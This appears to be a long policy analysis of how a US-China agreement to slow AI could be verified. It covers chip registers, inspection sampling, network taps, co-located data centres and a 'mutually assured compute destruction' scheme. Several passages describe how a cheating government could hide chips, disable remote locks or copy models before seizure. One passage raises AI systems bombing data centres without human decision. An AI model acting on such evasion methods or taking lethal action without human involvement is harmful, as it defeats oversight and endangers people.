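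In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares these rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax and Adderall, which require the factories that make the drugs and the pharmacies that buy them to register and accept inspections. The comparison supports his point that the paperwork would fall on factories and large buyers, not on ordinary computer users. It is less helpful on cheating, because a drug inspector works for a government that wants pharmacies to obey the law, whereas the government licensing a data centre under Plan A might itself be hiding chips.

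Both schemes depend on a narrow supply chain. According to MIRI's draft, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print them. The United States has influence over all three. China's own chip industry is the main gap, because foreign suppliers' sales records don't show how many chips a Chinese factory produced. Inspectors would have to establish that on site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists this as the purpose of visits to chip factories.

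### Would Plan A find 98.5% of the chips?

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips. He concludes that Washington could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in audited sites. The project's own estimate doesn't support that conclusion.

The project estimates that a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips, starting one year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This range is an 80% confidence interval and assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. A reader quoted the estimate in the discussion below *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the project.

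The 98.5% figure therefore corresponds to the pessimistic end of the range, which is a cautious choice. But an 80% interval normally leaves about a 10% chance of an outcome beyond its upper end. The larger problem is that the project's percentages refer to the world's computing power, while Alexander applies his to China's. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, of which China has declared 2 million. Then 1.4% of the world's total is 280,000, or 14% of China's declared stock. Washington could have found 98.6% of the world's chips and still be unsure about those 280,000.

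The project's median estimate for the diverted stock is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that someone later discovers it. That is roughly 0.75% of the about 200 million that exist worldwide by the start of 2029 in the scenario. According to the follow-up post, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Some evidence on missing chips comes from smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median. If the world's stock is again 20 million, the median would be more than 3% of it, more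 than twice the upper end of the AI Futures Project's range.

A jointly run register should do better than that. The smugglers were evading one government's export rules, at a time when there were no inspectors in Chinese data centres and Beijing had no duty to declare anything. Under a joint register, Beijing could also declare the smuggled chips. But Epoch AI's estimate shows how many chips the US can lose track of after the first sale, and any register would have to start from those incomplete records.

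### How many racks must inspectors open?

Inspectors at a declared data centre would compare the hardware with the register. They wouldn't need to open every server rack, because checking a random sample can give them a good chance of catching a large fraud.

Call the number of racks N and suppose that the contents of d of them don't match the declaration. If inspectors choose n racks at random, any one altered rack escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. All d escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the chance of a miss that the inspectors will accept, and solving for n gives

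n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)).

If 50 of a site's 10,000 racks have been altered, inspectors must open about 450 racks at random (4.5%) to have a 90% chance of finding at least one altered rack. These inputs are illustrative, and the number of racks inspectors must open depends heavily on how many have been altered.

| Altered racks among 10,000 | Racks to open for a 90% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
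| 500 | 46 |
| 50 | 450 |
| 5 | 3,690 |
| 1 | 9,000 |

Sampling is good at catching the frauds that matter most to Plan A, because they involve many chips. It is less suited to MIRI's treaty, which sets a 16-chip limit. Some modern racks hold 72 chips, so a single rack can exceed the limit, and inspectors would have to open nearly every rack at the site to be 90% sure of finding it.

Repeated visits make detection much more likely. If the same 50 racks stay altered and the inspectors draw a new random sample of 450 each time, the chance of missing all of them falls from 10% after one visit to 0.1% after three. If opening an altered rack reveals the problem only half the time, because a swapped component looks right, the inspectors need to open about 900 racks to keep the chance of missing the violation in one visit at 10%. These figures assume that the host can't predict the sample or restore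 the altered racks after learning which ones the inspectors have chosen.

Honest mistakes would also complicate inspections. If clerical errors affect one rack in a hundred, a sample of 450 racks would turn up about four or five mismatches even at a site that is complying fully.

### What could the missing chips do?

Suppose again that the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and that 1.5% of them, or 300,000, are missing. At 10^15 operations a second, 40% utilisation and 90 days, they could perform

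300,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is about 300 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and nearly 200 times MIRI's figure for gpt-oss-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Leading companies seldom publish totals for their largest closed models, but 100,000 H100s running for 100 days is a rough guide to that scale. The missing chips could do more than two and a half times that much work, so even 1.5% could support a very large training run.

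The figure is an upper limit because it treats the missing chips as one well-connected machine. If they were H100s in one place, they would draw about 420 megawatts and be very hard to hide. Chips scattered over many sites are harder to find but harder to use together. According to Alexander's post on chip regulation, training spread over separate locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

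How much a hidden run would matter depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. Under Plan A, the licensed sites hold nearly all the world's chips and keep training better models, so a secret effort starts far behind. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a country with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under MIRI's treaty, everyone who complies stays below 10^24 FLOP, and the same hidden chips could perform a run 900 times larger. A reply in the discussion of the project's announcement argued that 100,000 secret chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring a good deal during a long halt. A critic answered that governments frightened enough to agree to a halt probably wouldn't try, and guessed that espionage would have a more than 70% chance of exposing them if they did.

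MIRI says AI chips typically last only a few years in service, so a hidden stock would shrink unless new chips reached it. This is a strong argument for putting auditors in chip factories, where they could cut off the supply even if they never found the hidden site. But better methods would make the remaining chips more useful. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after one year of unrestricted research, 16 chips could do in eight months what had previously taken two years.

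MIRI would therefore ban much AI research as well. Many useful experiments fit on eight chips, Scher notes, so enforcing that ban would depend mainly on interviews, logs and informants. The AI Futures Project would restrict new methods heavily but let the number of licensed chips grow. It reasons that a secret project can pick up other people's ideas but not their chips.

### What each kind of evidence can detect

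Auditors and intelligence agencies would combine several kinds of evidence, and the gaps in one would partly match the strengths of another.

| Violation | Counting chips on site | Supplier records | Satellites | Power data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared site, 100,000 chips | No: auditors don't know to visit | Probably, as a large gap in sales | Yes | Yes |
| Undeclared site, 1,000 chips | No | Sometimes; weak after resale | Unlikely | Unlikely |
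| Chips missing from a declared site | Yes | Yes, if the delivery figures are sound | No | Only in large numbers |
| Banned training on declared chips | No | No | No | Clues at best |
| Small research experiments | No | No | No | No |

Satellites and power data become less useful as sites get smaller, because smaller sites draw less power. If 100,000 H100s draw 140 megawatts, then 10,000 draw 14 megawatts and 1,000 draw 1.4, which is no more than many factories use. Sixteen draw about 22 kilowatts, less than half the output of a 50-kilowatt car charger. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects searches to become quite difficult below 100. Its own limit of 16 is therefore well below what it expects outsiders to be able to detect.

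To close the gap, MIRI's draft relies on sales records, whistleblowers and the host's own police. Police searches would work well against a private company hiding chips from its government, but would be worthless if the government was helping to hide them. The draft concedes that registering chips may not be enough in that case. More efficient hardware would widen the gap, because the same computing would use less electricity. This is one reason MIRI wants to ban research into better AI chips.

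Even for large sites, satellite images work best as a check on other sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent layer of verification because analysts can't rely on company publications alone. Supplier records work best where a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates who owns the world's leading AI chips from sales figures, company accounts, capital spending and studies of individual data centres. It finds that the largest cloud companies own most of the computing power. An American register could therefore begin with a handful of firms. Most of the effort would go into tracing the remaining chips, which are spread among many smaller buyers and resellers.

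The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has urged US intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor another country's AI computing without its cooperation. These methods would be most useful for undeclared sites, which inspectors have no right to enter until someone provides a reason to look.

### Checking what the declared chips are doing

Even with a perfect count of the chips, auditors would not know how they were being used. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, lists other claims that parties might need to check, including the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied and the uses of a finished model. Most work on data centres has focused on the narrower task of distinguishing the training of a new model from the running of an existing one.

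During training, thousands of chips must repeatedly share updates to the model, whereas serving customers requires little more than questions and answers to pass between racks. Over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second, sending a full one-terabyte update of a trillion-weight model would take 28 hours, but ordinary training shares updates every few seconds. Auditors could therefore let a site serve customers but remove or slow the fast links that ordinary training needs.

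*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from MIRI, reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits separated training from ordinary use. Amodo has built a prototype limiter. The method reveals very little about a company's secrets, because it restricts the amount of traffic without reading it. But the limit would probably slow banned training rather than prevent it, and it would weaken if researchers found ways to train with less communication. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

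Recording the traffic with network taps is more thorough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposes that auditors keep only digital fingerprints of the data passing between a cluster and the outside world. Auditors can later demand some of the original data, which the operator must send to a secure facility. The facility checks the data against the fingerprints, then reruns the declared computation to check whether it gives the recorded result.

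Auditors would need to rerun only a small random sample of computations. If they rerun one in a thousand, an operator who slips in 2,300 false ones has about a 10% chance of escaping detection (0.999^2300 ≈ 0.1). A long training run involves a great many computations, so even a small rerunning facility could catch it. This assumes that the recording devices capture all the traffic and that the auditors can recognise training when they rerun it.

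The difficulty is deciding who should own the computers that do the rerunning. If the inspecting country owns them, its auditors can see exactly which program ran, but the host's methods and its customers' questions may leak. If the host owns them, the secrets are safer, but the auditors can check only outward features such as the size of each job. Researchers have proposed designs for host-owned computers that limit the data and computing allowed per job so that no training run could fit, but these designs still need testing.

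*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* assesses which of these checks governments could securely put in place with one year's notice. It concludes that they could remove fast links and limit bandwidth. Rerunning a model's outputs is "probably" feasible, though it is unclear whether auditors could push hidden communication below 1% of traffic. Periodically wiping the chips' memory to stop a secretly trained model from building up there may be impractical, because each wipe would have to erase more than 99.99% of the memory. In an early test by Amodo, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

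Estimates of when verification equipment will be ready vary mainly because they refer to different equipment. Alexander gives one to two years for Plan A's monitoring technology. MIRI's draft cites two to five years for controls built into chips that could withstand a capable state, though less secure versions may be possible in months. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya found that basic engineering questions were still open, including whether the light in a fibre-optic cable needs amplifying after a tap splits it and whether factories could make enough taps. He recommended starting with pilots at sites that only run models. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to coordinate building one fully verifiable data centre. On this evidence, auditors could start counting chips and removing cables soon after an agreement, but rerunning work at the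 largest sites would have to wait for equipment that so far exists only as prototypes.

None of this equipment helps with chips that are missing from the register. A reader raised this problem with *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 design for checking how chips are used. Its author agreed that tracking chips was a very important problem but treated it as out of scope, and thought the solutions were more political than technical.

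### Who decides that a mismatch is a violation?

If auditors find five racks whose serial numbers don't match the register, they may have found a clerical error or part of a secret project. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026, objects that Plan A describes in detail how to make computing visible to both governments but has no decision procedures. Without them, the two governments could agree on what the auditors saw but disagree about whether it broke the deal.

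How much proof a government demands is partly a political choice. The Oxford Martin School leaves open how certain a verifying state needs to be, and links the design of verification to how the parties would enforce the agreement. A government that can respond to a suspicion by requesting another visit can accept weaker evidence than one whose only response is to end the treaty.

Under MIRI's draft, a government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the other side, the case goes to the executive council, which can find a violation only by consensus, so the accused government can block the finding. Five days is fast for diplomacy, but in that time a cluster of 100,000 H100s could do 17 times as much computing as the treaty allows for any single training run.

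## Could the two countries put research clusters where each can watch the other?

The two countries could settle who owns the computers that rerun a rival's work by putting them on a site that both can watch. This is called co-location, and the term covers very different arrangements. The Oxford Martin School describes a neutral data centre that would run checks for both sides. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two countries to develop AI together. Plan A would put each country's new data centres within the other's reach, with American sites in Mongolia, say, and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo explained that part of the plan in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026.

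| | Neutral checking centre | Joint laboratory | Plan A's sites abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines? | A neutral institution, such as a third country or an international body | A merged US–Chinese company with money from both governments | Each country's own companies; the host might get a share |
| Who guards them? | Both countries together | Not specified | Left open |
| Whose law applies? | Not specified | Not specified | Each country regulates its own companies; the host's powers are open to negotiation |
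| Who may enter? | People whom both countries approve | Researchers from both countries | The rival's auditors, perhaps also the host's |
| What if one side withdraws? | Either side may wipe the machines; the host could seize them | Not specified | The rival disables, seizes or destroys them |

The legal gaps would matter because a data centre on foreign soil normally comes under the host's courts and police. A treaty would have to settle what happens if, for example, a Mongolian judge orders a search of an American site.

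### A neutral place to run the checks

Suppose Washington wants to know whether a Chinese company's training run stayed within an agreed limit. The neutral centre, as the secure facility, would check the company's full records against the digital fingerprints taken during the run. Washington would learn the result but not the training method, and the company would not see the American test questions.

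The host of such a centre has an advantage because it can decide which people and equipment get in and can monitor the signals that come out. The Oxford Martin School therefore leans towards putting it in a third country not closely aligned with either side. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both governments. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy all devices with memory, in case someone stormed the building to read what was stored on them.

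For questions the software could not settle, a human assessor could read the disputed files inside the centre and send out a single bit, meaning "compliant" or "not compliant". One low-tech suggestion is to signal the result with a flag that both sides can see from far outside the fence. Because the assessor would remember the files, they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or leading AI company for some years. In the extreme version, assessors would live for years at a site with no outside connections, which the Oxford Martin School itself considers unworkable in most cases.

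A neutral centre would limit what foreign inspectors see on home soil, but they would still have to examine the hardware in the company's own data centre closely at the start and return when the company replaced machines. There they would be looking at racks and cables, while the secrets went to a building that neither government controlled alone. Work on such a centre could plausibly begin at once, but nobody has publicly shown how to secure one against a determined state, let alone against two that both have access to it.

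### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib regard AI disarmament as a non-starter because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines and economic growth that might come from it, while a country that gives up nuclear warheads can spend the money on something more useful. But a finished model costs almost nothing to copy, so whichever country was ahead could give its model to the other, and neither would have a military lead.

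The leading country might hand over an inferior model and keep the best one. To address this, Goldstein and Salib propose merging a top American company with a top Chinese one (OpenAI and DeepSeek become "OpenSeek") and making the result the best AI laboratory in the world. Both governments would channel their AI investments into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because an excellent model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

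Each country's own researchers work in the joint laboratory, so neither government needs to inspect it, but both still need to inspect other sites. The arrangement is reassuring only while no better laboratory exists, and either country could start a secret project from what its researchers had learned at OpenSeek. To rule that out, each government would have to know where the other's chips were. Splitting computing power equally also requires counting chips.

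The proposal also leaves open where the laboratory's computers would be located. Goldstein and Salib expect the laboratory to amass the world's largest stock of AI computing power. If all of it were in the United States or China when the partnership collapsed, that country would keep it.

### How mutually assured compute destruction would work

Plan A lets the number of chips grow, so if the deal failed after several years, both countries would be racing with far more computing power than they had at the start. The AI Futures Project's safeguard, which Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours, is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the AI chips the other has added since the deal.

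1. Each country builds its new data centres in a third country that its rival can easily reach. China borders Mongolia, and the United States borders Canada.
2. The new chips contain a lock. American chips work only while they keep receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips need one from the United States.
3. Each country watches the other's research, mainly through activity logs that the laboratories must publish as they go. If something alarms it, it complains, bargains and perhaps threatens tariffs.
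4. If that fails, and it fears the research more than it fears losing its own chips, it stops sending the codes. It can also send troops to seize the site. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips before the troops can take them.
5. The other country does the same in return, and both are left with roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

Besides cheating, Kokotajlo mentions that a breakdown could start when a government stops letting others see its research, or with a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI.

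He recommends both the lock and the foreign sites, although either might be enough. Cutting off the codes would physically hurt nobody, but each government would worry that the other had found a way around the lock. A building near the rival's border is crude but much harder to fake.

The codes are the encrypted "continue" messages described in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan. Each message would need an expiry time, or the chips' owner could record one and reuse it forever. A message valid for a week may give a cheat almost a week of computing after the rival stops sending, but if messages expire after an hour, a damaged cable could shut down much of a country's AI.

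Governments could also share the power to issue such permissions, as the Oxford Martin School suggests for chip licences in general. If five parties held keys and any three could keep the chips running, the chips would stop only if at least three refused. This would protect a country from one hostile or erratic leader, but it would also prevent a frightened government from stopping the chips on its own, which Plan A is meant to allow.

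### Would the threat deter anyone?

The argument for deterrence is that a government that started a banned training run on its new chips would lose them as soon as the rival noticed and reacted, and would have only its older chips to continue with. Seizing a site in Mongolia is also less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington. Kokotajlo wants carrying out the threat to badly hurt the government that does it, so that governments use it only against something they fear even more and don't start "deleting each other's compute left and right" over a trade dispute.

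Forethought objects to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Fear of retaliation stops nuclear powers from launching their missiles, but in Plan A it would stop a government from punishing the other for cheating. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American chips and lose its own in retaliation, or keep its chips and join the race.

The choice can be put as a rough inequality. Let p be the chance, in Beijing's view, that the American project ends in catastrophe for China, L the loss if it does, and C the cost to China of losing its new chips. If destruction would reliably prevent the catastrophe, China should go through with it only when

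p × L > C.

If C is a tenth of L, Beijing has to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. C would grow each year as the economy came to depend on AI. It would also include more than chips, because a country that kept its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild. Plan A therefore puts these within the rival's reach too, and Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy.

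China would have another reason not to carry out the threat. In Plan A, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. Of the older chips, which the threat doesn't cover, the United States has 80% and China has 8%. Destroying everything else would therefore increase the American advantage from less than 2:1 to 10:1. American leaders could work this out too, and might reasonably doubt that China would ever do it.

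Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He described to 80,000 Hours a future in which a new president favours faster AI, American companies believe they have found a safe route to superintelligence, and other governments are unconvinced but too nervous to wreck their own economies. The United States goes ahead, betting that they will not act. He still prefers this to the present course, because the world would have had several extra years to study the risks, and because the other governments would have held back only if they thought the danger fairly small. This is a fair defence of Plan A as a whole, but a weaker one of compute destruction, which does not prevent the American project in this scenario.

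Forethought raises the possibility of one remedy, which is to program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without a human decision. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also make a false alarm far more dangerous. It would also be hard to reconcile with the understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, under which humans stay involved in military decisions.

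### False alarms and valuable hostages

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, points out that nothing reveals a dangerous AI project the way radar reveals a missile launch. It compares the situation to a nuclear stand-off in which the only warning is a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that someone has launched, or might have. Governments would also have to consider how else a rival might use its power over their chips. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, Beijing could gain an advantage by destroying everyone's chips. Beijing, in turn, might fear an unstable American president.

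A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose on the governments and would welcome a better design. He maintained that openness about research plus the threat of destruction would improve on the status quo, even if countries had to improvise the rest. The critic answered that the lack of structure would itself deter governments from signing. This seems right, because the danger from advanced AI is uncertain and spread across the world, while the treaty would give a specific rival the power to cripple a country's economy as soon as it took effect. A procedure for judging alleged violations would help, but it would also take time.

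The other country could have very little time to respond to cheating. Forethought notes that a cheating country could prepare by secretly disabling the locks and readying troops to defend its sites. It could also copy its new model elsewhere before it lost the chips. Forethought suggests barring each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres and from anywhere near the host country. It is easy to imagine this working for Chinese sites in Canada, next to the United States. American sites in Mongolia would be next to China, with nobody to defend them.

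The scheme also becomes harder to run with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might go near the United States and some near China. The United States could then destroy only part of Europe's computing power and would have to trust China to destroy the rest.

### The "dry tinder" argument

Even if each side could destroy the other's chips, both might decide not to. They would then race with everything Plan A had allowed them to build. Forethought compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and using the time to fill the city with wooden scaffolding.

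The fire is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes such an explosion about five times faster. If G is the growth in computing power since the deal, the speed-up is therefore

5^(log₁₀ G).

In Plan A's scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033, which gives a speed-up of 25, and another hundredfold by 2040, which raises the speed-up to about 625. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. The 2040 figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates a rule of thumb over a 10,000-fold increase in computing power. But if it is even roughly right, the explosion would be over before a "continue" message valid for a day expired, and before a government that took a weekend to decide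 had made its decision.

Banned methods would also accumulate. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and governments then agree which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could start using all the banned ones at once.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone will see a faster one as hardly worse. Forethought is more worried about the case in which a chip shortage would have prevented an explosion altogether, but Plan A supplied the chips.

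Its alternative is to freeze the number of chips and let methods improve slowly. If that deal failed, anyone racing would first have to spend time building more data centres. Governments could also change course more easily, since adding chips later is simpler than persuading countries to scrap trillions of dollars' worth of them. Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative" and said he would be very happy with a version of Plan A along those lines. He still prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, whereas chips can be destroyed. He also suspects that new methods cause more of the danger than additional chips do, and says a world with plenty of chips could use safer designs that need ten times the computing power.

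Forethought isn't sure which route is safer either. But the alternative has a clear advantage on co-location, because there would be few new data centres to put in Mongolia or Canada and much less reason for either country to hold the other's economy hostage.

### What would the hosts get?

Mongolia wants data centres. In August it signed agreements for 863 megawatts of capacity during a UN conference in Ulaanbaatar, as Brkic reported in *Mongolia positions itself as Asia's next data centre hub* (2026), and it was offering investors tax relief, cheap energy, land and cold weather. These are ordinary commercial deals, and they are small by Plan A's standards. That capacity would power about 600,000 H100s, or 0.3% of the 200 million H100-equivalents that exist in the scenario by early 2029. Newer chips would do more with the same electricity, but Mongolia would still need an enormous building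 programme. Its only neighbours are China and Russia, so the chips' owners would depend on one or the other for every overland cable and lorry route.

Canada would be harder to persuade. Kyle Corbitt, one of the critics quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, couldn't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the pitch was "we chose you since you're a soft target for the US". The post's reply was that this isn't an especially hard part of the problem as long as the economics work out. That addresses jobs and investment, but not the objection to being a soft target. Canada would be agreeing in advance that American troops might one day cross its border to take over buildings full of people, and that China might use force to oppose them.

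When 80,000 Hours raised the likelihood of protests, Kokotajlo said the planners could pick a different country. He thinks many would volunteer, because a host could bargain for money, a share of the data centres and the ability to see what happens inside them. The host could also destroy the chips, which would give a country like Mongolia more influence over AI than it could get any other way. He considers this a large concession by the two powers, and thinks disputes over who gets such influence could make the deal fail.

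Astral Codex Ten gives the host countries a smaller role. In Alexander's summary, other countries join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in return for benefits, including data centres on their territory. He adds that their participation isn't strictly necessary. The two accounts are hard to reconcile for a country that houses much of America's or China's computing power, because such a host could demand a proper vote and threaten to close the site if it didn't get one.

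A neutral checking centre would raise this problem on a much smaller scale. The Oxford Martin School expects the host to gain little diplomatic or military power from it, and even less if several countries each had one. Closing a centre would interrupt verification but leave both economies running.

### Does co-location ease the sovereignty problem or move it?

Plan A moves much of the auditing abroad. American auditors would examine China's new chips in Canada, so Beijing would not have to let the auditors into new sites in Guizhou. But the chips China had before the deal would still be in China, as would its chip factories, and auditors would want to see both, so some foreign inspectors would still have to come.

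Each government would also give up more than privacy. An inspector can learn a company's secrets and report a violation, but can't shut down the host's economy. A government that refuses to let a rival's engineers walk through its data centres is unlikely to prefer a treaty that lets the rival disable those data centres. Some people told Kokotajlo's team that the United States would never build its data centres in Mongolia, while others thought that politicians would never trust a remote kill switch.

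The two countries could start with much less at stake. The Oxford Martin School suggests they might move computing power to neutral territory gradually and in step, so that each transfer reassures the other side and gives both a little more to lose by leaving. A first transfer of a few thousand chips would show whether American and Chinese guards could run a building together and what the host wanted in return, though it would not deter cheating.

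## Why would Beijing object to foreign auditors?

Even if China put its new data centres abroad, American inspectors would still want to see the chips and factories it has at home. No Chinese official appears to have said in public whether Beijing would let them in. Any account of China's objections therefore has to draw on what officials have said about slowing AI, sovereignty and American motives, on Chinese law, and on how China has bargained over inspections before.

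### What Chinese officials have said

Amodei's essay of 12 September called for a worldwide slowdown but also urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Two days later, Reuters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry for comment. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, Guo replied that everyone should promote open and inclusive AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of governing it. He did not say whether China would slow down, and he did not mention verification. Reuters's question covered both the slowdown and Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead, so it is hard to tell which of the two Guo was rejecting.

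On 8 December, Bloomberg asked more directly whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had said that the industry should not pause on its own without a verifiable global slowdown that included China. Mao Ning, another spokesperson, neither accepted nor refused, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 8, 2026*. She called for prompt action to strengthen safeguards and keep AI from getting out of control, and pointed to the UN and other multilateral bodies as the place to discuss safety.

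The ministry has been firmer on sovereignty. In August, replying to American pressure on other countries to choose sides, it urged respect for the "digital sovereignty of all nations", according to Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026). In November, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, Mao objected to closed and exclusive circles, the Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported. Guo was warmer in September about the dialogue with Washington, placing it within a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

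State media have been harsher than the ministry. A Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian, the broadcaster-linked account that later previewed the November dialogue, said that before substantive talks the United States would have to prove its own companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (Bloomberg, 2026). The account often signals official thinking but does not speak for the government. A government that demanded equal audit rules would find it awkward to reject audits on principle, though the account's condition was not an offer to admit inspectors.

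Outside analysts go further than any of these statements. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and called AI a "core sovereignty capability", which is Su's phrase rather than Beijing's. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw more common ground, because China's latest AI safety framework, published in September, covers systems that improve themselves. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports both comments. MIRI, which wants a halt, has collected encouraging official remarks in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Concern about runaway AI is a reason to want an agreement, but Washington cannot infer from it what access Beijing would accept.

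### Sovereignty and non-interference

Since the 1950s, China has made non-interference in other countries' internal affairs a central principle of its foreign policy. Having an American count server racks would be a fairly mild intrusion, but MIRI's draft treaty would also let American inspectors veto all but the smallest training runs at declared Chinese sites. A Chinese company would then need a foreign official's permission to do research in China that Chinese law allows. Treaty inspectors also usually have immunity from arrest, which could recall the treaty-port era, when many foreigners in China answered only to their own consuls' courts. Chinese schools teach that era as part of a national humiliation.

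Censorship makes the problem worse. Chinese rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train models to comply partly during post-training. An inspector checking a limit on post-training would therefore read examples that teach a model which political questions to avoid. Beijing would not want an American newspaper to publish these examples, even though they have nothing to do with the pace of AI.

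A defender of inspection can answer that signing a treaty is itself a use of sovereignty. China has accepted foreign inspectors under nuclear and chemical agreements, Chinese inspectors would have the same rights in California, and either country could withdraw. This answer is good where inspectors only observe, but much weaker where they can veto a company's work. Beijing would therefore be more likely to accept an agreement that let inspectors report violations but did not require their approval for training runs.

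### Military and state secrets

The Chinese government encourages civilian technology companies to supply the armed forces, so a commercial data centre open to auditors may also run military work. A full register of China's chips, with addresses, could also serve as a target list. Chinese planners can point to Iran, where in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that international inspectors had been visiting for years. Accepting inspections did not protect those sites, whether or not the inspectors' reports helped the attackers.

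Beijing can also point to UNSCOM and to the current activities of American intelligence agencies. On 9 December a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about a *Washington Post* story that the CIA was helping leading American AI companies keep their lead over China. She said that China was "gravely concerned" and accused US intelligence agencies of stealing other countries' trade secrets (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2026*). An American inspectorate would probably have to recruit from those same companies. Bloomberg had earlier reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese officials feared an adversary could use Anthropic's Mythos model as an offensive weapon. An inspector's knowledge of a Chinese network's layout would be more useful to a country that has such a model.

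Managed access would meet part of this objection. The largest data centres are already visible to satellites, so their locations are not much of a secret, and the host could keep inspectors away from military systems altogether. It would be harder to agree on how much computing to exempt. Suppose China had 2 million H100-equivalents and exempted 2% of them, or 40,000 chips. Running at 40% of top speed for 90 days, these could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 40 times the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. An exemption of that size might be acceptable under Plan A, but not under MIRI's treaty. Washington would want its own exemption too, and neither military would want to explain how many chips it needed.

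### The fear of being held in second place

American leaders have given Beijing good reason to think that a slowdown would preserve an American lead. Amodei wrote of keeping democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". Trump played down the calls for a slowdown the next day, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Bessent had said in May that Washington could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

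Fudan University cites Stanford figures in which the best American model scored only 2.7% higher than the best Chinese one on a popular comparison site in March 2026, although private investment in AI was about 23 times larger in the United States. A Chinese official might reasonably conclude that China has nearly caught up by using its chips and money better, and that a freeze would stop it from closing the remaining gap.

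How far this is true depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the best Chinese models are six months behind:

- If both countries stop improving their models on the same day, China stays six months behind for as long as the agreement lasts.
- If both accept a ceiling at the level of the best American model, Chinese companies can work their way up to it and the gap closes.
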